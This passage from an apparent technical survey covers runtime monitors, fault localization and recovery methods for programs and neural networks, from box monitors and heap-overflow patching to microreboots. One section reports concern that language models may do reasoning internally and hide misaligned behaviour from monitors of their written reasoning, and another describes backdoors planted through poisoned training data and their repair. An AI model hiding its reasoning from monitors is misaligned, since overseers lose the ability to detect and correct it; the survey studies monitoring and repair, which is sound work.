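where $v$ is the list of new activations, $\mu$ the average list in the training data, and $\Sigma$ a table of how the units vary together. A monitor using this distance warns when it exceeds a threshold. The method assumes that the activations follow a bell curve, which Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan consider arbitrary.

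A more recent tool, *Prophecy* (2025), learns rules about activations in several layers, some typical of correct classifications and others of incorrect ones. For a new input, it counts how many rules of each kind apply. It then labels the classification "correct" or "incorrect" according to the larger count, or "uncertain" if there is a tie.

### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Many of these methods come from research on *out-of-distribution detection*, which tries to recognise inputs unlike the data on which a network was trained. The idea behind it is that networks do well on familiar inputs and badly on unfamiliar ones. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a safety monitor should be judged by whether it finds wrong outputs, and that unusual inputs are a poor substitute. They define the scope of a network $f$ as the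 set of inputs on which it is correct,

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

where $\Omega(x)$ is the true answer. An input can be unusual and still within the scope, as when the network recognises a truck in an overexposed photograph. A monitor that rejects it raises a false alarm. An input can also resemble the training data and be outside the scope, and a monitor that looks only for unusual inputs will accept the wrong answer.

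It is also unclear how far an input must differ from the training data to count as unusual. Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of photographs in steps, and a network's accuracy on them fell from 94 percent to 80, 55 and finally 38 percent. The photographs on which it scored 80 percent differ from the training data, but rejecting them all would discard four correct answers for every wrong one.

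To measure how much the difference matters, they simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, using labels that show which test inputs came from outside the training distribution. They tested it with two networks and 27 test sets, which contained objects from classes absent from the training data, blurred or otherwise altered images, or images deliberately changed to cause errors. Even with new classes, the easiest case, the perfect detector missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors in most tests. It missed a larger share in the other two cases.

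The 7 percent figure probably makes the detector look better than it is. A network is bound to be wrong about objects from unknown classes, so each of these test sets contained many errors of the kind the detector is designed to find. In a system that rarely meets unknown objects, mistakes on ordinary inputs would make up a larger share of the errors, and the detector would miss all of them.

Guérin and colleagues also tested a real box monitor. On average, it caught 75 percent of the errors, and 68 percent of its warnings were correct. Leaving misclassified training inputs out of the boxes raised the share of errors caught to 77 percent and barely changed the share of correct warnings. These averages again come from test sets with many unusual inputs.

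Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) find in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many of the methods are unsuited even to recognising unusual inputs. Some treat a network's uncertainty as a sign that an input is unfamiliar, but a network can also be uncertain about an ordinary input, such as a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9. Others look for activations far from those of the training data, which has similar problems. Larger models and more training data don't remove these errors, because the methods still measure something other than unfamiliarity.

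### Catch rates on runway images

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of monitor on a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. They trained the network on synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. The network was wrong on 20.2 percent of the test images, meaning that it missed the runway, reported one that wasn't there, or placed it too inaccurately.

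The first monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the range for which the designers intended the network. The second measures four properties of the image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, and rejects values that are extreme compared with the training images. The third is a box monitor on the values just before the network's output. The shares in the second and fourth columns follow from the published rates:

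| Monitor | Share of errors caught | False alarms, as a share of all images | Share of warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 23% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Image properties | 20% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Boxes | 20% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 48% | 31.1% | 24% |

The network is wrong on about 20 percent of these images, so a monitor that rejected images at random would be right about 20 percent of the time. The first two monitors did hardly better. This matters less for the position monitor, whose purpose is to keep the network from being used in conditions it wasn't designed for. The box monitor did better than chance but still missed four out of five errors. With all three monitors on, the system rejected 41 percent of the images, and the network was still wrong on 18 percent of the rest.

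The results changed when Dario and colleagues added random noise to the images. Even under mild noise, the image-property monitor caught every error, but it also rejected practically every image, including the 68 percent on which the network was right. The box monitor caught only 12 percent of the errors under mild noise and 6 percent under the strongest. One likely reason is that it examines the values belonging to each runway the network detects, so it may have nothing to examine when noise makes the network miss the runway. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many correct outputs for use in safety-critical systems.

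*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), another proposal for landing systems, checks the activations for specific content. It first identifies the meaningful features on which the last stage of the network relies. If these are absent for a new image, the monitor discards the output, even if the image looks normal and the network's confidence seems high. This addresses a weakness of boxes and distances, which measure how unusual the activations are but not what they represent.

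### Predicting intervals for a controlled system

When a network controls a machine, a physical model can predict roughly what should happen next. Lan, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems*, use such predictions in a simulated cruise control, where a small network tells a car how to accelerate so that it holds a set speed or a safe distance from the car ahead. Their model has the form

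$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + F g(x_t) + w_t, \qquad y_t = C x_t + v_t.$$

Here $x_t$ contains the positions, speeds and accelerations of both cars at time $t$, $u_t$ is the network's command, and $y_t$ contains the measurements. The function $g$ models effects that grow with the square of the speed, $w_t$ is the outside disturbance, and $v_t$ is the measurement noise. The matrices $A$, $B$, $C$ and $F$ are known. The exact disturbance and noise are unknown, but the designers have to supply limits for both.

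An *interval observer* uses these limits to calculate a lower and an upper bound for each quantity. Every tenth of a second, it goes through four steps:

1. From the bounds on the cars' state, it calculates the range of measurements that the network may receive.
2. It finds the lowest and highest command the network could give for any measurements in that range.
3. It puts these bounds into the model, together with the latest real measurement, to obtain bounds for the next state and the next measurements.
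4. It reports a fault if the actual command or the next measurement lies outside its bounds.

A quick method for the second step ignores how the units depend on one another and gives loose bounds. Lan and colleagues instead describe each ReLU unit as either on or off and use an optimisation program to find the exact bounds. This took 6 milliseconds per step on average for a network with ten units in each hidden layer. Larger networks could take much longer.

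When a simulated fault slightly altered the command on its way to the engine, the observer detected it with the exact bounds but not with the loose ones. False data that misplaced the car ahead by up to 5 metres changed the network's command too little to leave its range under either set of bounds, but the check on the next measurement revealed this fault. A command outside its range doesn't by itself show whether a sensor or the engine control is at fault.

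The observer depends on the limits the designers set for noise and disturbance. If the real noise exceeds them, correct behaviour can trigger an alarm. If the designers set high limits to avoid this, the bounds widen and more faults stay within them undetected.

The check on commands also can't detect a defect in what the network has learned, because the bounds come from the network itself. If the network has learned to accelerate when the car ahead brakes, the command to accelerate lies within the bounds because the network's weights produce it for those measurements. A separate check can help by comparing the predicted positions and speeds with a safe region. If the whole predicted interval is inside the region, the car is safe as long as the model and its limits hold. If part of the interval is outside, the car may be in danger or the bounds may be too wide, and the observer can't distinguish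 the two cases.

### Reading a language model's activations

A monitor can read a language model's answers and the reasoning that many models write out beforehand. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a growing concern at the AI company Anthropic that this text will reveal less as models do more of their reasoning internally. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down the steps. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

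Monitors that read a model's activations don't depend on what the model writes. One way to make activations readable is to translate them into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) does this with two language models trained together, without human-written explanations. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. A good reconstruction shows that the description carries information about the activation, but it doesn't guarantee that every statement in the description is true.

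Lindsey thinks the concern about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. The interpretability team's monitoring work is aimed at misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words, rather than at ordinary factual mistakes.

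## Locating the cause of a detected error

A monitor often detects an error far from where it arose. In the web server, the missing comparison belongs well before the stray read that gets the process killed. The gap can be much larger when a program writes past the end of a buffer. The stray bytes may damage a record that the program doesn't read for another hour, and the code that then crashes is itself correct.

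How precisely the repairer must locate the cause depends on the repair. To restart part of a system, the repairer only needs to know which component is at fault. To insert a patch, the repairer needs to know the particular instruction where it goes. To change a network, the repairer needs a set of weights that is small enough to search but still includes weights that can correct the output.

### Comparing failed and successful runs

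*Spectrum-based localization* records which parts of a program ran during each request and looks for parts whose use coincides with failure. A part can be anything from a block of code to a whole component. A common measure is the Ochiai score, which comes from biology:

$$s = \frac{\text{failed runs that used the part}}{\sqrt{\text{all failed runs} \times \text{all runs that used the part}}}.$$

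Suppose the web server has handled ten requests, of which two failed and eight succeeded:

| Part | Failed requests that used it | Successful requests that used it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a video's index | 2 | 1 | $2/\sqrt{2 \times 3} = 0.82$ |
| Accepting a connection | 2 | 8 | $2/\sqrt{2 \times 10} = 0.45$ |
| Logging a failed request | 2 | 0 | $2/\sqrt{2 \times 2} = 1.00$ |

The score correctly places the index code above the connection code. But it ranks the logging code first, even though that code only reacts to the failure. This happens because the score measures how closely running a piece of code coincides with failure, not whether the code causes it. The ranking also can't show that a comparison is missing, because it ranks only code that exists.

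Abreu, Zoeteweij and van Gemund (2007), in *On the Accuracy of Spectrum-based Fault Localization*, tested the score on 120 faulty versions of seven small C programs, each with one defect. On average, a developer working down the ranking could ignore about 80 percent of the blocks of code. In the largest program, which had 124 blocks, that would leave about 25 to inspect. This is precise enough to help a developer but too imprecise for an automatic patch.

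Missed errors make the ranking of suspect blocks worse. In one example, a function that sorts fractions swaps the numerators but not the denominators. Given 4/1, 2/2 and 0/1, it makes wrong swaps, but later swaps happen to cancel the error, so the result is correct. The run counts as a success even though the defective code caused an error in it. Over six inputs, only one of which fails visibly, the defective block scores 0.58 and the next-highest block 0.50. If a monitor had also caught the cancelled error, the scores would have been 0.82 and 0.71.

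### Restarting the right component

The cause of an error is easier to locate when there are few candidates. In 2010, Sözer, Abreu and colleagues combined the Ochiai score with restarts of single components in MPlayer, a media player of about 700,000 lines (*Increasing System Availability with Local Recovery based on Fault Localization*). They divided it into three units, each in its own process: the user interface, the audio output, and a core containing everything else. A manager passes messages between the units and records which ones are active. A run is successful if it ends with a finished video frame or user command, and failed if it ends with a crash or deadlock.

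The unit that crashes may not contain the defect. If the interface sends the audio unit a message that overflows a buffer, the audio unit crashes. Restarting only the audio unit doesn't help for long, because the interface can send the same kind of message again.

Sözer and colleagues planted defects in all three units, and the score ranked the defective unit first every time. When the crashed unit was not the defective one, restarting the crashed and defective units together shortened the average recovery by 32.8 percent, compared with restarting the crashed unit alone first. When only a full restart would work, starting with one shortened it by 13.9 percent. The abstract presents the average of the two figures, 23.4 percent, as a gain in availability, but it is a reduction in recovery time.

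Restarting one unit took 83.8 percent less time than restarting the whole player. While the audio unit restarted, the sound stopped for about a second and the video continued. The test was fairly easy because the ranking had six candidates and certain button presses reliably triggered the planted defects.

### Exterminator

A patch needs a more exact location. ClearView finds one by looking for learned invariants whose violation coincides with failure. For some memory errors, a program's own data can reveal the location. *Exterminator* (Novark, Berger and Zorn, 2008) describes a system that runs several copies of a program with their data at different places in memory and compares the damage.

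Programs written in C or C++ request blocks of memory, known as objects, from a region called the heap. If a program writes more into an object than it can hold, the surplus overwrites whatever comes next. The damage shows which object the surplus hit but not which object it came from. Exterminator finds the source as follows:

1. It gives the same input to several copies of the program. Each copy has a heap about twice as large as it needs, and places every object at a random free position.
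2. It fills freed space with a *canary*, a random number chosen when the copy starts. If the number has changed at a later check, the program has written where it shouldn't. A crash or a difference between the copies' outputs also raises the alarm.
3. It saves the heap of every copy and matches objects by the order in which the program requested them. The 500th object is the same one in every copy, though its address differs.
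4. It finds the damaged spots and looks for an object that lies the same distance before the damage in every copy.
5. It identifies the place in the code that requested this object, the *allocation site*. From then on, it adds enough padding to every object requested there to hold the surplus. The running copies load this patch without a restart.

The fourth step works because the surplus always lands at the same distance from the overflowing object, whatever happens to be there. Any other object can be at that distance in every copy only by chance. Take a heap with $H$ objects and $k$ copies. Once an object's position relative to the damage is known in one copy, each of the other $k-1$ copies repeats it with probability $1/(H-1)$. There are $H-1$ objects to consider, so the expected number of chance matches is

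$$(H-1) \times \frac{1}{(H-1)^{k-1}} = \frac{1}{(H-1)^{k-2}}.$$

With two copies, this gives one chance match. With three copies and 10,001 objects, it gives one in 10,000.

Detecting the damage is less certain, because the overflowing bytes may miss the canaries. In the worst case, the chance of missing them in all three saved heaps is 42 percent. But when Novark and colleagues planted 30 overflows of 4, 20 or 36 bytes in a test program, Exterminator located and corrected every one from three saved heaps. In the web cache Squid, it traced a real overflow to one allocation site after three runs and fixed it with 6 bytes of padding.

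The randomized heap slowed programs by about 25 percent on average. The slowdown was 7 percent on standard benchmarks and 81 percent on programs that request memory constantly. These figures are for one copy of a program, and running three copies at once also takes roughly three times the computing resources.

Matching objects by order fails when the order changes between runs, as it does in the Mozilla browser with even slightly different mouse movements. Exterminator therefore has another mode, which collects statistics over separate runs and tests whether objects from a particular site lie near damage more often than expected by chance. This mode found a known Mozilla overflow after 23 runs when the user opened the harmful page immediately, and after 34 when the user visited other pages first.

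Exterminator also handles objects that a program frees too early and then keeps using. Writes to such an object damage the same object in every copy, whereas an overflow damages different ones. If the program freed the object at time $t$ and the error appeared at time $T$, both counted in memory requests, the patch delays the release by $2(T-t)+1$ requests.

These errors were harder to locate. Comparing heaps located only four of ten planted errors. In four others, the program only read the freed object, which left no damage to compare. In the remaining two, the damage spread so far that it destroyed the evidence. The statistical mode located all ten, but needed 22 to 34 runs for each. Exterminator doesn't look for stray reads, so it wouldn't find the missing comparison in the web server.

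### Choosing which weights to change

A record of which parts ran does not help locate the fault in most neural networks, because every weight takes part in the computation for every input. In the example with ten requests, every weight would get the same score, 0.45. The repairer instead has to measure how much each weight matters.

Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, present Arachne, an early method of this kind. It considers only the weights leading into the last layer and calculates two quantities for each, using the inputs that the network got wrong:

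- The *gradient* is how strongly the loss, a measure of how wrong the output is, reacts to a small change in the weight.
- The *forward impact* is the weight multiplied by the activation it receives, which is its present contribution to the output.

Arachne first keeps the weights with the largest gradients, 20 for each wrong input. From these, it selects every weight that no other weight beats on both gradient and forward impact. Suppose three weights have gradients of 5, 3 and 2 and forward impacts of 1, 4 and 3. Arachne drops the third, because the second is higher on both, and keeps the other two. In the experiments with five wrong inputs, about five weights usually remained.

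It then searches for new values with *particle swarm optimization*. A hundred candidate sets of values move around, each drawn towards the best set it has found so far and the best that any candidate has found. Arachne rates a candidate by

$$\frac{N_{\text{patched}} + 1}{\text{Loss}(I_{\text{neg}}) + 1} + \frac{N_{\text{intact}} + 1}{\text{Loss}(I_{\text{pos}}) + 1},$$

where $I_{\text{neg}}$ contains the wrong inputs and $I_{\text{pos}}$ contains 200 inputs that the network classified correctly. $N_{\text{patched}}$ and $N_{\text{intact}}$ count how many of each the changed network gets right.

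Sohn and colleagues tested Arachne on deliberately undertrained networks. It corrected a single misclassified image in 20 percent of attempts for clothes, 37 percent for animals and vehicles, and 63 percent for traffic signs. It never succeeded when it changed randomly chosen weights in the same layer instead.

The photograph network's most common mistake was classifying cats as dogs. An Arachne repair based on five such pictures reduced this mistake by 27.5 percent in the training data and 21.3 percent in the test data. But over all the test images, the repair corrected 106 classifications on average and broke 98, about half of them pictures of dogs. Retraining on the same few examples corrected 549 and broke 452. Arachne broke fewer classifications than retraining, but it mostly traded one kind of mistake for another. Sohn and colleagues describe it as shifting the network's priorities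 until someone can retrain it properly.

### Measuring each unit's contribution

SHARPEN, a more recent method from *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), also looks at earlier layers. It is based on the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among players. Each player's share is the average amount it adds across all the orders in which the players could join. Suppose unit A alone raises a network's score by 2, unit B alone by 0, and both together by 6. Then A adds 2 if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its share is 4. B adds 0 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its share is 2. The exact calculation takes far too long for a large network, so SHARPEN uses an approximation that needs only one backward pass through the layers.

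The main example is a *backdoor*. An attacker adds images with a hidden mark to the training data, so that the network later assigns any marked image to a class of the attacker's choice. SHARPEN calculates each unit's contribution to the output for a marked image, once in the attacked network and once in a clean version. The score of unit $j$ is the difference:

$$C(j) = \left| S_{\text{faulty}}(j) - S_{\text{clean}}(j) \right|.$$

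SHARPEN ranks the layers by their average difference and then ranks the units within the highest-ranked layers. It then searches for new weights for the top units.

On one image network, changing the top-ranked units cut the backdoor's success rate by 99 percent and accuracy by 0.6 percent. The same search on randomly chosen units cut the success rate by only 0.5 percent, so nearly all the benefit came from choosing the right units. The results were best with 20 units, because smaller sets left out units the repair needed and larger ones made the search harder. Locating the units took 4 to 12 seconds, and a complete repair averaged 80 seconds over three networks.

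However, the comparison requires a clean version of the network. In the backdoor example, this is the network from before the attack, and an operator who still had it could switch back to it. Sun and colleagues also name the computation needed to estimate Shapley values as an obstacle for very large models.

### Which behaviour of a controller made the difference

The cause of a learned controller's failure may be easier to express as commands than as weights. In *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues (2023) look for the controller responses that caused a failure, using Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of cause. Roughly, a set of responses caused the failure if replacing them with different responses would have prevented it and replacing only some of them would not have.

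Their test case is a simulated car in a valley that has to reach the top of the right-hand hill within 110 steps. A network chooses the engine command $u_t$, between −1 and 1, from the position $p_t$ and velocity $v_t$:

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + v_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t + 0.0015\,u_t - 0.0025\cos(3p_t).$$

On steep slopes, gravity is stronger than the engine, so the car must first roll up the left-hand hill to gain speed. The network failed to reach the top in time when the car started at rest near the bottom. The method then took these steps:

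1. Divide the possible positions and velocities into 252 cells and the commands into 20 levels. The controller becomes a table with one command level per cell. Check in the simulator that the car still fails with this table.
2. Fill in tables at random until the car succeeds with one of them.
3. Move the entries of the successful table back towards the original ones, level by level. Keep each change if the car still succeeds.
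4. Treat the remaining differences as the cause, and the new table as the repair.

The repaired table differed from the original in 153 of the 252 cells. The car makes at most 110 decisions before the deadline, so at least 43 of the changed cells played no part in the successful run, and the diagnosis can't be minimal. A single pass through the table can leave unnecessary changes, because a cell that matters when the method checks it may stop mattering once later changes alter the car's path.

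The third step took 9,149 seconds, or 4,965 with a faster search, nearly all of it in the simulator. The method also needs an exact simulator without random effects, and the repair is sure to work only from the one starting position. The method is therefore better suited to analysing a failure afterwards than to saving the current run.

If the second step finds no successful table, Lu and colleagues conclude that the controller alone probably didn't cause the failure. After 3,838 unsuccessful tables, they can be 95 percent confident that at most 0.1 percent of all tables succeed. But there are $20^{252}$ tables, so an enormous number of successful ones could remain, as they acknowledge in general terms.

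### Where localization breaks down

When failures have different causes, a harmless part can rank above a defective one. Suppose the web server's two failed requests had different causes. A defective part used in only one of them, and in no successful request, would score $1/\sqrt{2 \times 1} = 0.71$. A harmless part used in both failures and one success would score higher, at 0.82.

Mixed mistakes also make networks harder to repair. Arachne corrected 49 percent of the pictures on average when given five cats that the photograph network had misclassified as dogs, but only 18 percent when given five misclassified pictures chosen at random. It changed about the same number of weights each time, but over 30 attempts it changed 145 different weights for the random pictures and only 86 for the cats.

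Some errors may not come from any small set of weights. Vares and Johnson (2025), in *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair*, point out that a network's wrong predictions come from a combination of its structure, its input data and complex interactions among its units. The backdoor in SHARPEN's test seems to have been unusually concentrated. When Sun and colleagues tried to reduce racial bias in a network that predicts income, changing random units cut the measured unfairness by 36 percent, compared with 91 percent for the top-ranked units. The ranking helped, but many other units evidently affected the bias too.

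Most of these methods need more failures than a running system can tolerate. In the tests by Abreu and colleagues, the Ochiai ranking needed about six failed runs on average to reach its best accuracy, and adding successful runs sometimes reduced its accuracy. Exterminator's statistical mode needed at least 15 failures to locate an object freed too early. After a single failure, every part that ran only in that request has an Ochiai score of 1, so the repairer can't tell these parts apart without rerunning the request or waiting for another failure.

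## Keeping a program running after an error

Some ways of keeping a program running need little or no diagnosis. The least intrusive is a *retry*, which repeats the failed operation. A *rollback* returns the program to a saved earlier state, called a *checkpoint*, before trying again. A *restart* discards the state in memory and begins again. None of them changes the code, so they help only if something else is different the second time.

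### Deterministic and transient defects

A *deterministic defect*, or Bohrbug, makes the program fail whenever it gets the same input. The missing comparison in the web server is one, because the malformed video leads to the same stray read every time. A *transient defect*, or Heisenbug, makes the program fail only under passing conditions such as timing. For example, one part of a server may delete a temporary file that another part needs to read. The request fails only on the rare occasions when the deletion comes first, so a retry will probably succeed.

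Engineers long assumed that most defects in released software were transient, since testing should catch the ones that fail every time. Lowell, Chandra and Chen (2000), in *Exploring Failure Transparency and the Limits of Generic Recovery*, point to evidence against this. Two of the three had gone through bug reports for the Apache web server, the GNOME desktop and the MySQL database, and picked out 139 serious bugs in released versions. They then sorted the bugs by whether the failure depended on anything outside the program:

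| Program | Bugs | Independent of the environment | Needs a lasting condition | Needs a passing condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache | 50 | 36 (72%) | 7 (14%) | 7 (14%) |
| GNOME | 45 | 39 (87%) | 3 (7%) | 3 (7%) |
| MySQL | 44 | 38 (86%) | 4 (9%) | 2 (5%) |
| All three | 139 | 113 (81%) | 14 (10%) | 12 (9%) |

Retrying normally gets a program past only the bugs in the last column, which make up 5 to 14 percent of the bugs in each program and 9 percent overall. Many of the others were simple oversights. For example, Apache crashed on very long web addresses, and MySQL crashed when asked to count the rows of an empty table. A full disk is a typical lasting condition, since the disk is usually still full when the program tries again.

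The true share of transient defects may be higher, because users may not report failures they can't reproduce. The table also counts defects, not how often each one causes a failure, and the reports date from the late 1990s. But other studies that Lowell and colleagues cite also found that transient defects were a minority, at 5 to 29 percent.

The classification assumes that recovery restores the program's entire state and then repeats every request. Many systems do not need recovery to be this strict. A restart clears a memory leak, in which a program keeps claiming memory and never releases it, but a rollback that restores the entire state does not. A web server can drop the request with the overlong address and keep serving everyone else. Inhwan Lee and Ravishankar Iyer found in 1993 that backup processes on Tandem's fault-tolerant computers recovered from 82 percent of software faults,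 often because the backup started from a different state or never repeated the failed task.

### Restarting one component

Restarting a whole server interrupts everyone using it. In *Microreboot* (2004), Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues tried restarting only the faulty component. They tested this on eBid, a Java auction site with separate components for tasks such as registering users, searching and bidding. A *microreboot* stops the requests passing through a component, releases its memory and restarts it, while the other components keep working.

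Microrebooting a component is safe only if the component holds no data that will be needed afterwards. eBid therefore keeps accounts and bids in a database and login sessions in a separate store. If a microreboot interrupts a transaction, the database undoes it. A request that arrives while the component is restarting can get the reply "try again in two seconds", which web browsers have a standard way of handling.

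A recovery manager chooses which component to restart by keeping a score for each one. When a request fails, the manager adds a point to every component that the request should have passed through, and it restarts a component when its score crosses a threshold. If requests keep failing, it restarts progressively larger parts of the system: the web interface, the whole application, the Java process and finally the operating system, after which it calls a human.

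Restarting a single component took 411 to 601 milliseconds, compared with 19 seconds for the Java process. With 500 simulated users and three planted faults, Candea and colleagues counted an average of 3,917 failed requests per process restart and 78 per microreboot. At that price, false alarms hardly matter. Forty-nine unnecessary microreboots followed by a necessary one cost

$$50 \times 78 = 3{,}900$$

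failed requests, still slightly fewer than one process restart. A monitor could be wrong 98 percent of the time and users would be no worse off.

Microreboots fixed planted deadlocks, infinite loops and leaks inside components. Leaks in the underlying server software and flipped bits in the process's memory needed a larger restart. The most awkward faults replaced a value with a plausible but wrong one, for instance by swapping two users' identities. A microreboot got the site working again, but wrong entries could remain in the database until someone corrected them by hand.

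Candea and colleagues found no published study of faults in such systems, so they chose the faults on the advice of people in industry. Their results show which faults a microreboot can cure but not how common those faults are. Candea and colleagues also state that most bugs that escape testing are transient or involve leaks, which seems to contradict the table above. The difference is partly because a microreboot deliberately discards state, so it can cure leaks that a full rollback would restore. Neither method fixes a deterministic defect.

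### When the saved state contains the error

Restarting a program loses anything it had stored only in memory. Checkpoints preserve that information. Lowell and colleagues asked whether an operating system could use checkpoints to hide every failure from the user without the program's help. They found that the operating system would have to follow two rules.

The first rule is that a program must save the result of an unpredictable event before showing any output that depends on it. Suppose a program flips a coin, prints "heads" and crashes. If it rolls back to a point before the flip, it may then print "tails", and the user will have seen output that no correct run could produce. The second rule is that the program must not save too much. It must never take a checkpoint from which it is bound to crash again.

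The two rules can conflict, as in this sequence:

1. A message arrives at an unpredictable moment.
2. Because of the timing, the program clears too much memory and sets a neighbouring pointer, a stored memory address, to zero.
3. The program displays a line on the screen.
4. The program uses the pointer and crashes.

Recovery may succeed from a checkpoint taken before step 1, since the message may arrive at a different moment next time. A checkpoint taken after step 2 contains the damaged pointer. One taken between steps 1 and 2 contains an intact pointer but is just as useless, because nothing unpredictable happens before the program damages the pointer again. Yet the first rule requires a checkpoint between steps 1 and 3. If the defect is deterministic, recovery fails even from a checkpoint taken at the start of the program.

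To find out how often checkpoints capture the damage, Lowell and colleagues planted faults in the text editor nvi and the database Postgres. In about 35 percent of the crashes, the program had taken a checkpoint after the faulty code ran. They combined this with the bug study, taking 15 percent as the highest plausible share of transient defects:

$$0.15 \times 0.65 \approx 0.10.$$

Lowell and colleagues estimate that general-purpose recovery would fail for about 90 percent of application crashes. Deterministic defects account for 85 percentage points of that figure, and badly timed checkpoints account for about 5. The estimate applies bug statistics from three programs to crash tests on two others, which they call somewhat questionable. It also leaves out checkpoints taken between the unpredictable event and the faulty code, and including them would raise the failure rate.

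Programs recovered from operating system faults much more reliably, because the system often crashed before it had damaged the program's own data. Recovery failed after 15 percent of these crashes for nvi and 3 percent for Postgres.

Saving less of a program's state also lowers the chance of saving corrupted state. In a later experiment by the two researchers who did the bug study, general checkpoints saved corrupted state in 34 percent of the faulty Postgres runs. Postgres's own recovery, which keeps only completed transactions, did so in 1 percent. But someone has to write such recovery code for each program.

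### Discarding writes and inventing values

For deterministic defects, the program has to do something different when it reaches the faulty code. The failure-oblivious computing of Rinard and colleagues does this crudely. Their C compiler adds code that discards writes outside a buffer and supplies made-up values for reads outside one. The program then continues with the next instruction.

The web server would read the ten real index entries correctly and get made-up values for the other 990. It would not touch forbidden memory, so the operating system would not kill it, and it would not send out anyone else's data. The code that follows may reject the nonsensical index or send the viewer a broken video, but other viewers would notice nothing.

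Rinard and colleagues describe a real case in the mail program Mutt, which converts folder names from one text encoding to another. The conversion can lengthen a name by a factor of 7/3, but Mutt reserves only twice the original length plus one byte. A name of 30 bytes that grows by the full factor needs 71 bytes, including the zero that marks its end, and gets 61. What happens next depends on the compiler:

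- With an ordinary compiler, Mutt writes the surplus over neighbouring data and crashes.
- With a compiler that stops the program at the first invalid access, Mutt exits before its window appears.
- With the failure-oblivious compiler, Mutt loses the end of the name. It asks the mail server for a folder with the shortened name, and the server replies that there is no such folder. Mutt already has code for this reply, so the user sees an error message and can open other folders.

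The file manager Midnight Commander contains a loop that can run past the end of a buffer while searching for a slash. If the values invented for these out-of-bounds reads never include a slash, the loop never ends. The compiler therefore cycles through all the small integers, supplying 0 and 1 more often because programs read them most.

All five programs in the test survived inputs that exploited known defects. The last column compares the time for ordinary requests with that of the unmodified program, as Rinard and colleagues measured it:

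| Program | What triggered the error | What happened instead of a crash | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pine (mail) | Sender field with many special characters | The message list showed a shortened sender | 1.3 to 8.1 times |
| Apache (web) | Address that matched a rule with more than ten parts | Correct page, since Apache never uses the extra parts | 1.03 to 1.06 times |
| Sendmail (mail delivery) | Specially made mail address | Sendmail rejected the address as too long | 3.6 to 3.9 times |
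| Midnight Commander (files) | Archive with many links | The links appeared as broken | 1.1 to 1.8 times |
| Mutt (mail) | Folder name that grew too much | "No such folder" | 1.4 to 3.6 times |

The three interactive programs, Pine, Mutt and Midnight Commander, still responded too quickly for a user to notice a delay, except when copying a large directory, which took half a second instead of 0.38 seconds. A fourfold slowdown would matter more on a busy mail server.

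Restarting a program is no substitute for keeping it running after an error. Pine processes the harmful message every time it starts, because the message stays in the mailbox. A version that stops at the first invalid access can therefore never show the user any mail. Restarting does work for Apache, because its main process replaces any worker process that dies. But under a stream of malicious requests, the failure-oblivious version served 5.7 times as many legitimate requests as the version that stopped and restarted its workers.

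### Diverting a crash into existing error handling

Mutt recovered because its programmers had written code to handle a missing folder. Other systems deliberately send a failing program to such error-handling code. A *rescue point* is a place in a program, typically a function, that can already report failure to the code that called it. When the program crashes after that point, the ASSURE system restores the state saved there and makes the function return its error value. The program then behaves as if an expected error had occurred.

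*FIRestarter* (Bhat, van der Kouwe and colleagues, 2021) lists ASSURE among the systems that handle deterministic defects but need someone to mark the suitable places first. FIRestarter avoids this manual step by using calls to standard libraries, which provide ready-made functions for tasks such as opening files or reserving memory. These calls can fail for reasons outside the program, so programmers usually write code to handle the failure.

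One example comes from NGINX. The server calls a library function to set an option on a network connection, does some work of its own, and then calls another function to attach the connection to an address. Suppose the code between the two calls crashes:

1. FIRestarter has been recording every change to memory since the first call. It undoes these changes.
2. It runs the same code again, in case the defect is transient.
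3. If the code crashes again, FIRestarter undoes the changes once more and makes the first call appear to have failed, by replacing its result with −1.
4. NGINX's own error handling takes over. It writes a message to the log, closes the connection and returns an error.

The crashing code never runs a third time. For the malformed video, FIRestarter could perhaps make the call that read the file appear to fail. The viewer would then get an error page, while everyone else's connections stayed open.

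Only some library calls are suitable. Bhat and colleagues analysed 101 functions and found that 61 can report an error. For 49 of those, FIRestarter can also reverse, postpone or disregard what the call has done. They report that on popular web servers, FIRestarter covered at least 77 percent of the *recovery surface*, the parts of the run in which a crash can be diverted this way.

Recording every change to memory is slow in software. Some processors can do it in hardware, but the attempt fails if there are too many changes or the processor is interrupted. When FIRestarter always tried the hardware first, NGINX's throughput fell by 69 percent. Bhat and colleagues then had each stretch of code switch permanently to software once more than 1 percent of its hardware attempts had failed, which reduced the loss to 21 percent. They report an overall loss of at most 17 percent for the web servers.

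FIRestarter needs no bounds checks, but it reacts only to crashes. If a server reads out of bounds but stays within its own memory, it doesn't crash and FIRestarter does nothing, unless another tool turns the error into a crash. Recovery also depends on how well the program handles errors.

### ClearView's patches

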